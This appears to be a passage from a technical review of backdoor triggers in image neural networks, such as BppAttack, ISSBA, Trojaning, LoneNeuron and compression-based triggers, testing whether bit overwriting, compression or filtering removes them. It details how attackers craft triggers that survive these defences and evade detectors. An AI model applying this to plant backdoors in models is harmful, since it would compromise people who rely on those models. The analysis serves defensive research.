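With *k* = 4, for example, the values from 128 to 143 have the same upper four bits. Adding 1 moves only 143 into the next group, which starts at 144. After overwriting, one value in 16 has jumped by 16 levels and the other 15 show no change, so the average shift is still one level. Subtracting 1 lowers the average by one level in the same way. Setting the low-order bits to zero instead of randomising them also leaves an average shift of *s*.

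The table applies this to a pattern that adds or subtracts one level at each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The last column is the root-mean-square error that overwriting causes.

| Bits overwritten | Values whose upper bits change | Size of each jump | Average shift per value | Typical noise per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 2 levels | 1 level | 0.7 levels |
| 2 | 768 | 4 levels | 1 level | 1.6 levels |
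| 3 | 384 | 8 levels | 1 level | 3.2 levels |
| 4 | 192 | 16 levels | 1 level | 6.5 levels |

This is a calculation, not a measurement, for the kind of trigger Wang and colleagues used. Their pattern also left a margin around the picture, so it covered only about three quarters of the values.

A neuron whose weights match the full pattern gains 3,072 levels from it. With four bits overwritten (*k* = 4), it still gains 3,072 on average, from 192 jumps of 16 levels, but the overwriting adds a random error of about 361. If a network has removed most of the picture and the remaining content has a standard deviation of 10 levels, this noise lowers the simple detector's success rate only from 99.7% to about 99.0%.

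The pattern Wang and colleagues used in their experiments should be even harder to mask with noise, because it repeats each random element over a block of pixels and a network can average out the noise across the block. It would therefore probably survive the defence that Wang and colleagues recommend against the hidden text of Li and colleagues.

### Where the argument fails

The calculation holds only if the remainders are spread evenly, and in flat areas they are not. Wang and colleagues used a strength of 10 levels for MNIST, where most pixels are exactly 0. Adding 10 to these pixels gives 10, and subtracting 10 gives 0 after clipping, so the upper four bits stay 0000 either way. In the white strokes, subtracting 10 from 255 gives 245, whose upper four bits are still 1111.

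Overwriting four bits would erase this trigger everywhere except along the grey edges of the digits. A pattern one tenth as strong would largely survive in a photograph. The choice of *k* also matters more here than usual, because with *k* = 3 the change from 0 to 10 reaches bits that are not overwritten, so much of the trigger remains.

Wang and colleagues did test another way of damaging the input, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. On MNIST, a window three pixels wide reduced the attack success rate only from 96.8% to 95.2%, and clean accuracy from 98.3% to 97.5%. On the Belgian traffic signs, the same window lowered the success rate from 98.7% to 81.0% and reduced clean accuracy by 11 points.

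The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because clean accuracy fell to 67.0% with the smallest window and 12.1% with the largest. The success rate stayed above 96% for every window, but at 12.1% accuracy the model may be classifying nearly every image as a dog, the target class.

Adding noise can also fail against visible triggers. *Mask and Restore* (2023) reports that weak Gaussian noise did not lower the success rate of a small coloured patch trigger on CIFAR-10, and that strong noise may destroy the image content.

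### A trigger made of missing shades

BppAttack, the attack by Wang, Zhai and Ma that viewers could not distinguish from clean images, has no fixed pattern to add. Its trigger is a reduced number of shades. For a colour value *v* and a new depth of *d* bits, the attacker computes

T(*v*) = round(*v* × (2^*d* − 1) / 255) × 255 / (2^*d* − 1)

At the default of *d* = 5, the 32 levels are about 8.2 apart. For a pixel value of 138, the first step gives 138 × 31 / 255 = 16.8, which rounds to level 17. That level corresponds to 139.8, which rounds to 140, so the new value is 2 higher than the original. Dithering compensates in the neighbouring pixels to preserve the area's average brightness. How much a given pixel changes therefore depends on the picture around it.

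Wang, Zhai and Ma found that changes this small are hard for a model to learn through ordinary training. They therefore added examples with other small perturbations, calculated to push a clean picture towards the target class, and trained the model not to treat these as the trigger. An attacker must control the training process to do this. The resulting universal attack succeeded 99.91% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the model's clean accuracy was 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for a model without the backdoor. The success rate fell at *d* = 7, where rounding moves a value by no more than one level.

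They also report 99.79% on MNIST, but *3S-Attack* (2025) found that the method consistently failed to produce working triggers there. It attributes the failure to the clipping of pixel values that exceed the permitted range. Another likely cause is that 0 and 255 are both among the 32 levels, so rounding leaves the background and the solid strokes unchanged. Neither explanation accounts for the 99.79% reported originally.

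### When the defence imitates the trigger

Reducing the number of shades is also a defence. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed it against adversarial examples, on the reasoning that most of the 256 levels are irrelevant to recognising an object. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements it with almost the same formula as BppAttack, but rounds down and does not dither. A defender who runs it at five bits reduces every clean picture to the same 32 levels that mark a triggered one.

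Zeroing the lowest three bits comes close to this. It also leaves 32 levels, the multiples of 8, which nearly match BppAttack's levels at the dark end of the scale and differ from them by up to 7 pixel values at the bright end. A model that responds to missing shades might therefore classify clean pictures as the target class. This risk is unconfirmed and may not arise, because the zeroed pictures lack the dithering and BppAttack's training teaches the model to ignore perturbations that merely resemble the trigger.

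Random bits avoid the problem because they fill in the missing shades. After a defender randomises the three lowest bits, both clean and triggered images can contain any pixel value from 0 to 255.

Overwriting still does not make the two pictures identical, because dithering moves some values into a different group of eight. To preserve the average of an area of 138s, dithering has to change most of them to 140 and about 22% to 132. Of these two values, only 140 shares its upper five bits with 138. Averaged over all pixel values, dithering would change the upper bits roughly 30% of the time. The proof that overwriting works therefore doesn't cover BppAttack, and only an experiment could show how much of the attack's success rate would remain.

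Counting shades is a more direct check. A triggered picture has at most 32 values per colour channel, far fewer than most photographs. Wang, Zhai and Ma suggest that checking colour depth could expose their attack. The check only works if the software counts the shades before overwriting the least significant bits.

Blurring fine detail may also be more useful than adding noise. *Lite-BD* (2026) tested ten ways of altering and then restoring a picture against five attacks, including BppAttack, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Shrinking the picture to half its size and enlarging it again lowered the attack success rate most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening.

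### Noise written by a neural network

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ISSBA, an attack that also uses hidden text as the trigger but embeds it with a neural network. The attacker trains two networks together. An encoder takes a picture and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns a nearly identical picture. A decoder tries to recover the text from that picture. Training penalises both visible differences and decoding errors, so the encoder learns to spread the text over the picture as faint noise that fits the content.

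The noise is different for every picture. When Li, Li and colleagues added noise computed for one ImageNet picture to another, the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5% to 23.3%. On photographs of faces, it stayed at 98.1%. They think this may be because faces resemble each other.

They poisoned 10% of the whole training set in their main experiments, but poisoning 2% was enough for the attack to succeed more than 95% of the time. Accuracy on clean images from 200 ImageNet classes was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without the backdoor.

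This signal changes pixels by much more than the lowest bits can. The largest change averaged 83 levels on ImageNet, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 27.2 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of 11 levels. Overwriting four bits causes a typical change of only 6.5 levels. None of the six defences that Li, Li and colleagues tested reduced the bit depth, but overwriting is unlikely to remove the trigger because the noise it adds is weaker than the trigger.

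The ISSBA paper also shows that these averages are a poor guide to visibility. A rival trigger, a faint white square blended into the corner, had a much better ratio of 45.8 decibels, yet Li, Li and colleagues describe it as quite obvious on dark backgrounds.

### Patterns in the frequencies

A picture can also be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad and smooth to very fine. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses, calculates the strength of each pattern, called its coefficient. An attacker can change some coefficients and convert the result back into pixels.

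Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) attacked diffusion models this way in *Parasite*. These models generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The user gives the model a picture to modify. The attacker hides a drawing, such as a letter or a Chinese character, in that picture's coefficients, and the backdoored model produces the drawing instead of the requested picture. The attack succeeded 97.6% to 99.5% of the time on two widely used models.

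A factor λ sets the strength of the hidden drawing. At λ = 0.25, people could easily see its shape, and below 0.1 it was almost impossible to see. Chen and colleagues recommend 0.05. At 0.01, the model apparently could no longer detect the drawing, and its ordinary pictures were much worse. Luo and colleagues' texture block failed similarly at one or two bits.

Changing one coefficient changes many pixels slightly. The usual version of the transform works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and raising the coefficient for average brightness by 8 raises all 64 pixels by one level. Overwriting preserves that shift on average and adds an error to the coefficient of about 0.7 at *k* = 1 and 6.5 at *k* = 4, so a large enough change to the coefficient should survive.

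Chen and colleagues tested Parasite against only two programs that look for backdoors in diffusion models, Elijah and TERD, and neither found any. They did not reduce the bit depth. The nearest evidence comes from *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024), which attacked image compression networks. One aim of the attacks was to make the compressed files larger.

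FTrojan, a trigger that adds fixed amounts to chosen frequency coefficients, produced files of 5.60 bits per pixel. Reducing the input from eight to five bits per colour value lowered this to 3.22. A trigger optimised by the paper's own method fell only from 6.21 to 6.05. Both triggers use frequencies, so the location of the signal does not fully explain why one withstood the loss of three bits much better.

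### Why compression is harsher than overwriting

JPEG divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The standard step for the finest patterns is around 100 at quality 50. A random pattern of plus or minus one level changes a coefficient by only about 1, and the fine coefficients of most photographs are already close to zero, so they round to zero with or without the trigger.

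Overwriting the lowest bits preserves the trigger's average shift because the pixel values' remainders are spread evenly, so a few values are always close enough to a boundary for the shift to push them across. The fine coefficients cluster too far from a boundary for this to happen, so their shift disappears.

Li, Chen and Chen confirmed that many faint triggers depend on fine detail by filtering it out of triggered test pictures, which considerably reduced the attack success rate. Compression also removes fine detail, so it works against a wider range of faint triggers than overwriting does. Most pictures on the internet are compressed, so this often happens without anyone intending a defence.

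Compressing input images isn't a reliable defence. Jiang and colleagues tried it on backdoored image-to-image models, and it degraded the models' normal output more than it weakened the attack.

### Compression as the trigger

Some attackers use the traces left by compression as the trigger. In *Everyone Can Attack* (2023), Yang, Nguyen and colleagues did this by saving pictures as JPEGs, which needs no special software. The model learned to put compressed pictures in the target class. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the attack success rate was about 100%.

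The trigger partly carried over between formats. A CIFAR-10 model that had learned to respond to WEBP compression also responded to 92% of JPEG pictures, but a model that had learned to respond to JPEG compression responded to only 41% of WEBP pictures. A defender who compresses all incoming pictures could therefore set off this backdoor on all of them, just as zeroing the low-order bits might set off BppAttack.

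The attack breaks down if clean and poisoned training pictures all go through the same compression, because the traces no longer distinguish them. Li, Chen and Chen measured a 23.20% success rate on CIFAR-10 in that situation.

### Training a backdoor to withstand compression

An attacker who controls the training can prepare the model for compressed triggers. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, trained on each triggered picture *x* together with a compressed copy *x′*, using the loss

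*L*(*x*) + *L*(*x′*) + 0.1 × *D*(*x*, *x′*)

The first two terms penalise the model for not choosing the target class. *D* is the distance between the numbers that the two pictures produce in the last one or two layers, so minimising it teaches the model to represent them alike. The experiments used JPEG, JPEG 2000 and WEBP. After compression, ordinary backdoors had success rates below 10%, while this backdoor's success rate remained above 97%. It also withstood compression methods not used in training.

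An attacker could train against overwriting in the same way, by adding copies of triggered pictures whose low-order bits have been randomised. This should help an additive trigger, which remains in the picture despite the noise, but it cannot help a bit-replacement trigger confined to the overwritten bits.

### Hiding a trigger in the compressed file

Li, Chen and Chen considered a weaker attacker, who only supplies a dataset and can't influence the training. The attacker applies lossy compression to all the pictures, clean and poisoned, and the trainer opens the files with standard software.

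Their method relies on a normal feature of many compression programs, which can use more of a file's data for chosen regions than for others. They mapped the fine detail in each poisoned picture and set the program to preserve those areas. They gave the clean pictures maps taken from poisoned ones, so that the maps themselves would not become a trigger.

The next table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-18 after compression by a neural network. The WaNet trigger slightly warps the picture.

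| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ordinary compression | CIFAR-10, with maps | GTSRB, ordinary compression | GTSRB, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.53% | 94.91% | 30.61% | 89.34% |
| BppAttack | 44.17% | 96.23% | 42.25% | 87.23% |
| WaNet | 77.58% | 98.43% | 72.32% | 93.85% |

The maps preserve the triggers and can also activate the backdoor on their own. When Li, Chen and Chen left out the trigger but kept the maps, the attack's success rate was still between 41% and 48%. It fell below 1% only when they removed both.

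Their second attack does not use the original trigger. It compresses alternate squares of a checkerboard more strongly and preserves fine detail in the others, while clean images are compressed evenly. The model learns to recognise the uneven sharpness. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. Clean accuracy was 93.28%, compared with 93.57% without a backdoor. When the poisoned share of the training set was cut from 5% to 2%, the success rate was still 98.91%.

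Overwriting is unlikely to hide differences in sharpness that span whole squares, and adding Gaussian noise to the test pictures did not reduce the success rate.

A second round of compression worked better. On the traffic signs, JPEG at quality 50 lowered the success rate of an 8 by 8 checkerboard trigger from 100% to 73.27%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 90.02%. The same treatment reduced the restored FTrojan trigger's success rate to 10.83%. A simple detector trained to recognise the checkerboard's frequencies was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

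Optimising a trigger for one kind of processing doesn't necessarily help it survive another. Li, Chen and Chen also took Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct, and included a particular compression network when optimising its trigger. This raised the success rate with that network from 23.54% to 67.53%, but the same trigger reached only 11.07% with a different compression network.

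### What it costs to get past overwriting

An attacker who knows *k* can move a hidden text up to the next bit or add a pattern instead. The two options distort the picture by very different amounts. In the table, the text fills the whole bit plane just above the overwritten ones. The additive pattern is just strong enough to keep the simple detector as accurate as it would be for a one-level pattern without overwriting, assuming the remaining picture content has a standard deviation of 10 levels.

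| Bits overwritten | Change per altered value, text in the next bit | Peak signal-to-noise ratio, text | Strength of additive pattern | Peak signal-to-noise ratio, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 level | 51.1 dB | 1.00 | 48.1 dB |
| 1 | 2 levels | 45.1 dB | 1.00 | 48.1 dB |
| 2 | 4 levels | 39.1 dB | 1.01 | 48.0 dB |
| 3 | 8 levels | 33.1 dB | 1.05 | 47.7 dB |
| 4 | 16 levels | 27.1 dB | 1.19 | 46.6 dB |

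An attacker using the hidden text loses 6 decibels for each additional overwritten bit, while one using the additive pattern loses only 1.5 decibels in total. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a strength of 1.19 means changing about one value in seven by two levels and the rest by one. The loss is greater if the network can remove the picture more thoroughly. If only 3 levels of content remain, the pattern would need a strength of about 2.4 at *k* = 4 to keep its detection rate, but it would still be hard to see in most photographs.

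The attacker can also reduce the average distortion of a text by writing fewer bits, because each bit in a higher plane changes its colour value more. With four bits overwritten, 48 bits in the fifth plane give a pattern as strong as changing every colour value by one level. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is 45 decibels, but about 24 of the colour values change by 16 levels, and isolated specks that differ this much could be visible in a clear sky.

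Experiments with adversarial examples suggest that reducing bit depth forces an attacker to make larger changes to the image but does not stop the attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked an MNIST classifier whose input had only one bit per pixel, the strongest reduction possible. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the average distortion (Euclidean distance) rose from 1.38 to 3.86. Those attacks calculate a separate change for each image and need no backdoor, so for backdoor triggers the figures indicate only the direction of the effect.

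## Triggers built to amplify chosen neurons

A random additive pattern can survive overwriting, but the network has to learn it from scratch. An attacker who has a trained network can instead compute a pattern that some of its neurons respond to strongly, then retrain the network to link that response to the target class. This activation-amplifying trigger works through its effect on the network, so it does not depend on any particular bits of the pixel values.

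### The Trojaning attack

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to compute visible patches. The attacker downloads a published network, adds a backdoor and republishes it, without having the training data. The paper's main example was VGG-FACE, a 38-layer network that identifies people from photographs of their faces.

The attacker begins by choosing the patch's shape and position, such as a square or the outline of the Apple logo, and fills it with random pixel values. All pixels outside the patch are 0. The attacker also chooses a neuron inside the network and a high target value *v* for its activation. The aim is to minimise

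(*v* − *a*(*x*))²

where *x* is the patch and *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation when the network receives it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects this cost, using the same gradient method that normally adjusts a network's weights in training. Here the weights stay fixed and only the pixels inside the patch change, a little at a time. In one case this raised a neuron's activation from 0 to 107.06.

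Some neurons barely respond, whatever the patch looks like, so Liu, Ma and colleagues picked the neuron with the largest sum of absolute weights from the previous layer. For comparison, they also picked a neuron at random, and its activation stayed at 0. The backdoor built on the random neuron had an attack success rate of 47.4% and a clean accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 91.6% and 71.7% for the neuron chosen by weight.

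Without the training data, the attacker also has to invent pictures for retraining. For each person the network can name, the attacker starts from an average of many faces and adjusts the pixels until the network confidently classifies the picture as that person, although the result rarely looks like them. Each invented picture goes into the retraining set twice, once unchanged with its own label and once with the patch and the target label. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the neuron's link to the target class and weakens other links to that class, so ordinary faces still get the right names.

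Two simpler designs worked less well. A patch computed to excite the target class's output directly had a success rate of 18.7%, compared with 100% for one computed to excite an internal neuron in the same test. Using an arbitrary patch and strengthening whichever neurons responded to it gave 64%. Liu, Ma and colleagues explain that an arbitrary patch affects many neurons slightly and none strongly. Gu and colleagues did not need to optimise their yellow square in this way, but they could train on real pictures.

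With a logo-shaped patch covering 7% of the picture, the attack's success rate was 95.5% for people in the training data and 100% for people outside it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 78.0% to 75.4%. Computing the patch took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218 minutes, but generating the training pictures took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days). The attack also worked on networks for speech, age, written opinions and simulated driving. In the driving simulator, the car left the road when a billboard with the trigger came into view.

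### Why the patches were easy to see

Making the patch more transparent weakened the attack, mainly for people the network already knew:

| Transparency of the patch | Attack success rate, people in the training data | Attack success rate, strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

The paper's overview lists a 95.5% success rate for the logo patch at 70% transparency, which does not fit these figures. The 70% is probably the patch's opacity, because the square used in the comparison of shapes had exactly the success rate listed here for 30% transparency.

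Spreading the pattern out also made it less effective. A watermark stretched across the whole picture succeeded 59.1% of the time for people in the training data, compared with 86.8% for the square. Liu, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the network's pooling layers, which pass on only the highest value in each small region and so often drop a thinly spread pattern in favour of higher values from the picture around it.

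### Adding a penalty for size

Li and colleagues considered these patches even more obvious than those of BadNets. Their second attack also computes a trigger that excites a chosen neuron, but it penalises the trigger's size. They had the training data, so they did not need to generate any.

Li and colleagues chose a neuron from the penultimate layer of a trained ResNet-18. The target class's score is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, which are never negative. They picked the neuron with the largest weight for the target class because it raises that class's score the most for each unit of extra activation. Exciting several neurons at once proved difficult, and they found that this one was enough.

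They then looked for the trigger α that minimises

θ ‖*A*(α)[*I*] − *c* · *A*(α₀)[*I*]‖₂ + λ ‖α‖ₚ

The search starts from random Gaussian noise, α₀. *A*(α) lists the network's activations for input α, and [*I*] selects the chosen neurons from that list. The goal is to raise their activations to *c* times their starting values, and Li and colleagues used a *c* of 10. With only one neuron, the first pair of bars gives the distance between its activation and the goal. If the starting noise produces an activation of 0.3, the goal is 3, and an activation of 1.1 is still 1.9 short. ‖α‖ₚ is the size of the trigger, and *p* indicates how to measure it. The weights θ and λ determine how much each term counts.

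The terms conflict because a stronger pattern usually activates the neuron more. Li and colleagues therefore optimised in two phases. They first kept the size penalty low (λ = 1) and let the activation rise. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 2,000 steps for this, although the activation had almost stopped rising after 1,000. They then cut θ to a value such as 0.001, so that the optimiser mainly shrank the trigger. They also gradually reduced the step size to preserve the activation. They stopped when the trigger reached a chosen size.

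Finally, they carried out a universal attack by adding the trigger to training images from any class, giving those images the target label and retraining the network. They define the poisoning rate as a share of the enlarged training set, so 5% on CIFAR-10 means adding about 2,630 triggered images to the original 50,000.

### Three ways of measuring size

The choice of *p* determines what the trigger looks like:

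| Version | Size of the trigger | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | Faint noise over the whole picture |
| L0 | Number of changed pixels | A few strongly altered dots |
| L∞ | Largest change to any value | Noise with a cap on every change |

The L2 version uses the formula unchanged, but the L0 version cannot, because the number of changed pixels changes in whole steps and gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues instead eliminated pixels one at a time. In each round they optimised the trigger, estimated how much each pixel had contributed to the activation, and barred the one that contributed least from changing again. They continued until only the desired number remained. A five-pixel trigger in a 32 by 32 image requires eliminating 1,019 pixels.

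The L∞ version has a different difficulty. A penalty on the largest change affects only one value at a time, so the optimiser pushes that value down, another becomes the largest, and the process can go back and forth without improving. Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with

λ Σ max(α*ᵢ* − ϱ, 0)

which adds up the excess of every value above a cap ϱ. The cap starts at 1. Whenever all the values are below it, they multiply it by 0.9 and continue.

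The L∞ sizes in their paper are inconsistent. The description of the method gives final caps of 0.11 to 0.15. The results section states that the optimisation gets stuck below 0.6, so the experiments use larger values. But the tests of visibility and activation use 0.1, and an example picture uses 0.16. One L∞ trigger has an L2 size of 6.059, which requires a cap of at least 0.11 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Most of the figures fit together if 0.6 is a misprint for 0.06, but that is a guess.

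### Success rates and activations

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared their triggers with a Trojaning patch, using a 5% poisoning rate for each. The network's clean accuracy was 92.48% before the attacks.

| Trigger | L2 size | Activation at the start | Activation at the end | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning patch | 23.652 | 0.3251 | 0.5425 | 91.51% | 100% |
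| L2 version | 20.000 | 1.0908 | 3.4893 | 91.02% | 96.44% |
| L0 version | 24.025 | 0.3011 | 1.0912 | 91.17% | 99.77% |
| L∞ version | 6.059 | 0.0132 | 0.2189 | 91.18% | 99.50% |

The L2 and L0 versions raised the activation about 3.2-fold and 3.6-fold, well short of the tenfold goal. The L∞ version exceeded the goal with a nearly 17-fold increase, but its starting value was close to zero.

Much smaller L2 triggers also worked. On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the success rate exceeded 90% at every L2 size tested, including sizes below 5. On traffic signs, the trigger needed an L2 size above 9 to succeed more than 80% of the time. But a trigger of size 1 succeeded 91.92% of the time in a later experiment on the same signs, which used a different network and a poisoning rate of 10%. The network and the poisoning rate evidently matter as much as the trigger's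 size.

The L0 version rose to 100% on CIFAR-100 as Li and colleagues allowed it more pixels. It lowered clean accuracy on that dataset by at most 0.58 percentage points.

Amplification seems to make retraining quick, although the paper's figures vary. It gives two or three epochs in one place and five in another, and reports that the L2 version needed more than ten to exceed 90%. The hidden text trigger needed between 11 and 300 epochs, but that was for a single-pair attack, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

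After retraining, Li and colleagues added each trigger to 10,000 test images and measured the chosen neuron's average activation:

| Version | Size | Average on clean images | Average with the trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 20 | 0.2188 | 0.6288 | 2.9-fold |
| L0 | 25 | 0.3078 | 0.9911 | 3.2-fold |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.1975 | 0.7163 | 3.6-fold |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because of the raised activation, not the trigger itself. Their measurements don't establish this. Retraining teaches the network to respond to the trigger, so the chosen neuron might have become more active even if the trigger had started out as ordinary noise. The Trojaning patch raised its neuron's activation the least during optimisation, only 1.7-fold, yet it had the highest success rate. A better test, which they do not report, would be to retrain the same network with random noise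 of equal size and compare the activations and the number of epochs needed.

### More visible than the hidden text

The second attack hides its trigger less well than the first. These are the similarity scores on CIFAR-10, where a higher PASS and a lower LPIPS mean a closer match to the original:

| Trigger | PASS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaning patch | 0.9610 | 0.0414 |
| L0 version, size 5 | 0.9908 | 0.0313 |
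| L∞ version, size 0.1 | 0.9900 | 0.0295 |
| L2 version, size 10 | 0.9980 | 0.0156 |
| Hidden text of 500 characters | 0.9997 | 0.00014 |

All three versions score better than the patch, but the L2 version's LPIPS score is more than 100 times that of the text and worse than the 0.0079 of BadNets' single bright pixel. On traffic signs, the L∞ version's PASS score of 0.8904 was slightly below the patch's 0.8920, although Li and colleagues state that their triggers do better on both measures.

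People often noticed the L2 trigger too. In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed 213 students pairs of pictures and asked whether the two looked identical. The students said the pictures differed in 49.1% of pairs with an L2 trigger, 22.8% of pairs with BppAttack's reduced shades, and 4.3% of pairs of identical pictures. Changes are easier to spot beside the original picture, which an administrator would rarely have. Visibility also depends on the trigger's size, and Li and colleagues used L2 sizes from 1 to 20.

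### The trigger's size in pixel levels

To compare these triggers with the noise from overwriting, we need their sizes in pixel levels. Li and colleagues do not state their unit, but it is very unlikely to be pixel levels, because image files store whole numbers and a change of 0.1 levels would disappear when the attacker saved the picture.

They must have rescaled the pixel values first, which is normal before training. One common method divides them by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Another, called standardising, subtracts the dataset's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 64 levels for CIFAR-10. The typical change (root mean square) over the 3,072 values of an image is very different in the two cases:

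| L2 size | Typical change if values run from 0 to 1 | Typical change if standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 levels | 1.2 levels |
| 5 | 23 levels | 5.8 levels |
| 10 | 46 levels | 12 levels |
| 20 | 92 levels | 23 levels |

The reported trigger sizes suggest that the pixel values were standardised. The L0 trigger in the comparison with the Trojaning patch has an L2 size of 24.025. If values ran from 0 to 1, none could change by more than 1, so the trigger would have to alter at least 193 pixels, but the largest L0 size that Li and colleagues give is 25. With standardised values, the step from black to white is about 4 units, so 13 pixels could be enough.

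The similarity scores also suggest this. Hiding 500 characters in a CIFAR-10 image causes a typical change of 1.1 levels. If the shortfall in PASS and the LPIPS score both grow roughly with the square of the change, the scores for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs imply a change of between 3 and 12 levels for an L2 trigger of size 10. The upper end of that range is close to the standardised figure and far below 46. The estimate is crude because optimised noise may affect these scores differently from text.

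Wang and colleagues' random pattern of plus or minus one level has an L2 size of about 0.75 on the standardised scale, smaller than any L2 trigger that Li and colleagues report. It still worked on CIFAR-10 at a similar poisoning rate, though the network trained for 100 epochs. The main benefit of amplification may therefore be faster retraining rather than a fainter trigger.

### Amplified triggers and overwriting

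Li and colleagues presented both attacks in a 2019 paper, three years before Wang and colleagues suggested overwriting as a defence, so the second attack was not designed in response to it. Li and colleagues report no test of randomising the low-order bits, so any advantage the second attack has over the hidden text has to be calculated.

Overwriting the lowest one, two, three or four bits typically changes each value by 0.7, 1.6, 3.2 or 6.5 levels. If the pixels were standardised, an L2 trigger of size 5 changes each value by 5.8 levels, slightly less than overwriting four bits does. If they were on a 0-to-1 scale, the trigger changes each value by 23 levels, several times as much as overwriting four bits.

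Even when the trigger and the random errors are about equal in size at each pixel, the trigger has a much larger effect on a neuron whose weights follow its pattern, because the random errors mostly cancel out across the picture. If those weights are scaled to a total length of 1, a standardised trigger of size 5 raises the neuron's output by 5 × 64, or 320 levels. Overwriting four bits adds a random error of 6.5 levels to the same output, about a fiftieth as much. A trigger of size 1 would still raise the output by 64 levels, so the neuron could detect it easily, provided it could also remove most of the picture's own content.

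Like other additive triggers, this one keeps its average effect after overwriting, except in flat areas. Very small triggers may weaken before any defence acts, because changes of less than half a level are lost when the attacker saves the file.

A neuron in the penultimate layer is far more complicated than this simple detector, and noise might disrupt it in ways the calculation misses. Li and colleagues expected STRIP to disrupt their triggers, but STRIP blends a second image into the first, which alters the pixels much more than changing their last four bits does.

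The few dots in the L0 version of the trigger can differ from the original pixels by 100 levels or more. Overwriting the lowest four bits moves a value by at most 15, so most of that difference would remain.

The closest published experiment used the visible Trojaning patch. Liu, Ma and colleagues reduced the colour depth of incoming face pictures, with a 30% transparent patch covering 7% of the image:

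| Bits kept per value | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, people in the training data | Attack success rate, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.75% | 83.65% | 100% |
| 3 | 69.4% | 86.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 92.55% | 100% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 96.65% | 100% |

The attack became slightly more successful when only three bits were kept, which removes five, one more than the strongest overwriting considered here. Liu, Ma and colleagues attribute this to retraining, which had taught the network the patch's pattern. Another likely reason is that coarser colours remove some of the evidence for the person's true identity, which the backdoor has to outweigh. They do not report how many pictures without the patch were assigned to the target class at each bit depth, so some of the increase could come from the network tending to choose that class when the picture is poor. The experiment confirms that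 a strong trigger survives the loss of low-order bits, but it doesn't test a faint one.

In a separate experiment, they trained the network to misclassify clean pictures that had gone through median filtering, so that this defence would reduce accuracy too much for anyone to want it. With a window five pixels wide, clean accuracy fell from 68.95% to 65.4%, and the attack success rate for people in the training data fell from 86.2% to 62.65%. An attacker could try the same against overwriting, but the network would probably misclassify many ordinary photographs as well.

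### Several patches in one picture

Wang and colleagues describe RobNet (2021) as a variation on the Trojaning attack. It also selects neurons and computes triggers for them, but the attacker can place a trigger at up to eight locations in an image, or use several triggers at different locations. A defence that looks for one pattern in one place may therefore miss some of these triggers. Overwriting the low-order bits should affect them no more than a single patch of the same strength, because moving a patch does not make it depend on those bits.

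### Adding a neuron instead of exciting one

In LoneNeuron, the attacker inserts a new neuron that responds to the trigger, so the attack does not need an existing one that does. Seven lines of code add it directly after the network's first layer. The attacker must be able to change the code that defines the model, as someone who republishes a downloaded network can. In a survey by Liu, Li and colleagues, only 21.8% of practitioners reported inspecting the code of models they get from others.

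The first layer passes small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a number at each position. The attacker selects 32 of these numbers, writes them in binary and takes the sixth digit after the point (the 1/64 place) from each. The inserted neuron becomes active only if all 32 digits match a secret key. The chance of a clean picture matching by accident is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

The attacker's program tries small random pixel changes until the filters produce the right digits. No pixel value changes by more than two to five levels, depending on the dataset. Many different changes produce the same 32 digits, so the trigger has no fixed pixel pattern. The program can find 1,000 such changes for one picture in about two seconds or less. Liu, Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate with no loss of clean accuracy on image classifiers of several designs, including a ResNet-18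 trained on CIFAR-10.

They had also considered writing a fixed pattern into the least significant bits, but rejected the idea partly because a single-layer network could identify such pictures from their last bits with 99.8% accuracy. The same kind of detector could not learn to recognise LoneNeuron's pictures, and its accuracy stayed at 50%. In the test with pairs of pictures, participants called 4.5% of LoneNeuron's pictures different, almost the same rate as for identical pairs.

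The trigger is fragile because it must match exactly. Blending another picture into the image, as STRIP does, destroyed the trigger every time, and ordinary JPEG compression also breaks it. Liu, Li and colleagues dealt with compression by writing the trigger, compressing the picture, checking the result and trying again if the trigger was gone. On traffic signs at JPEG quality 80, more than 90% of triggers survived after 30 rounds.

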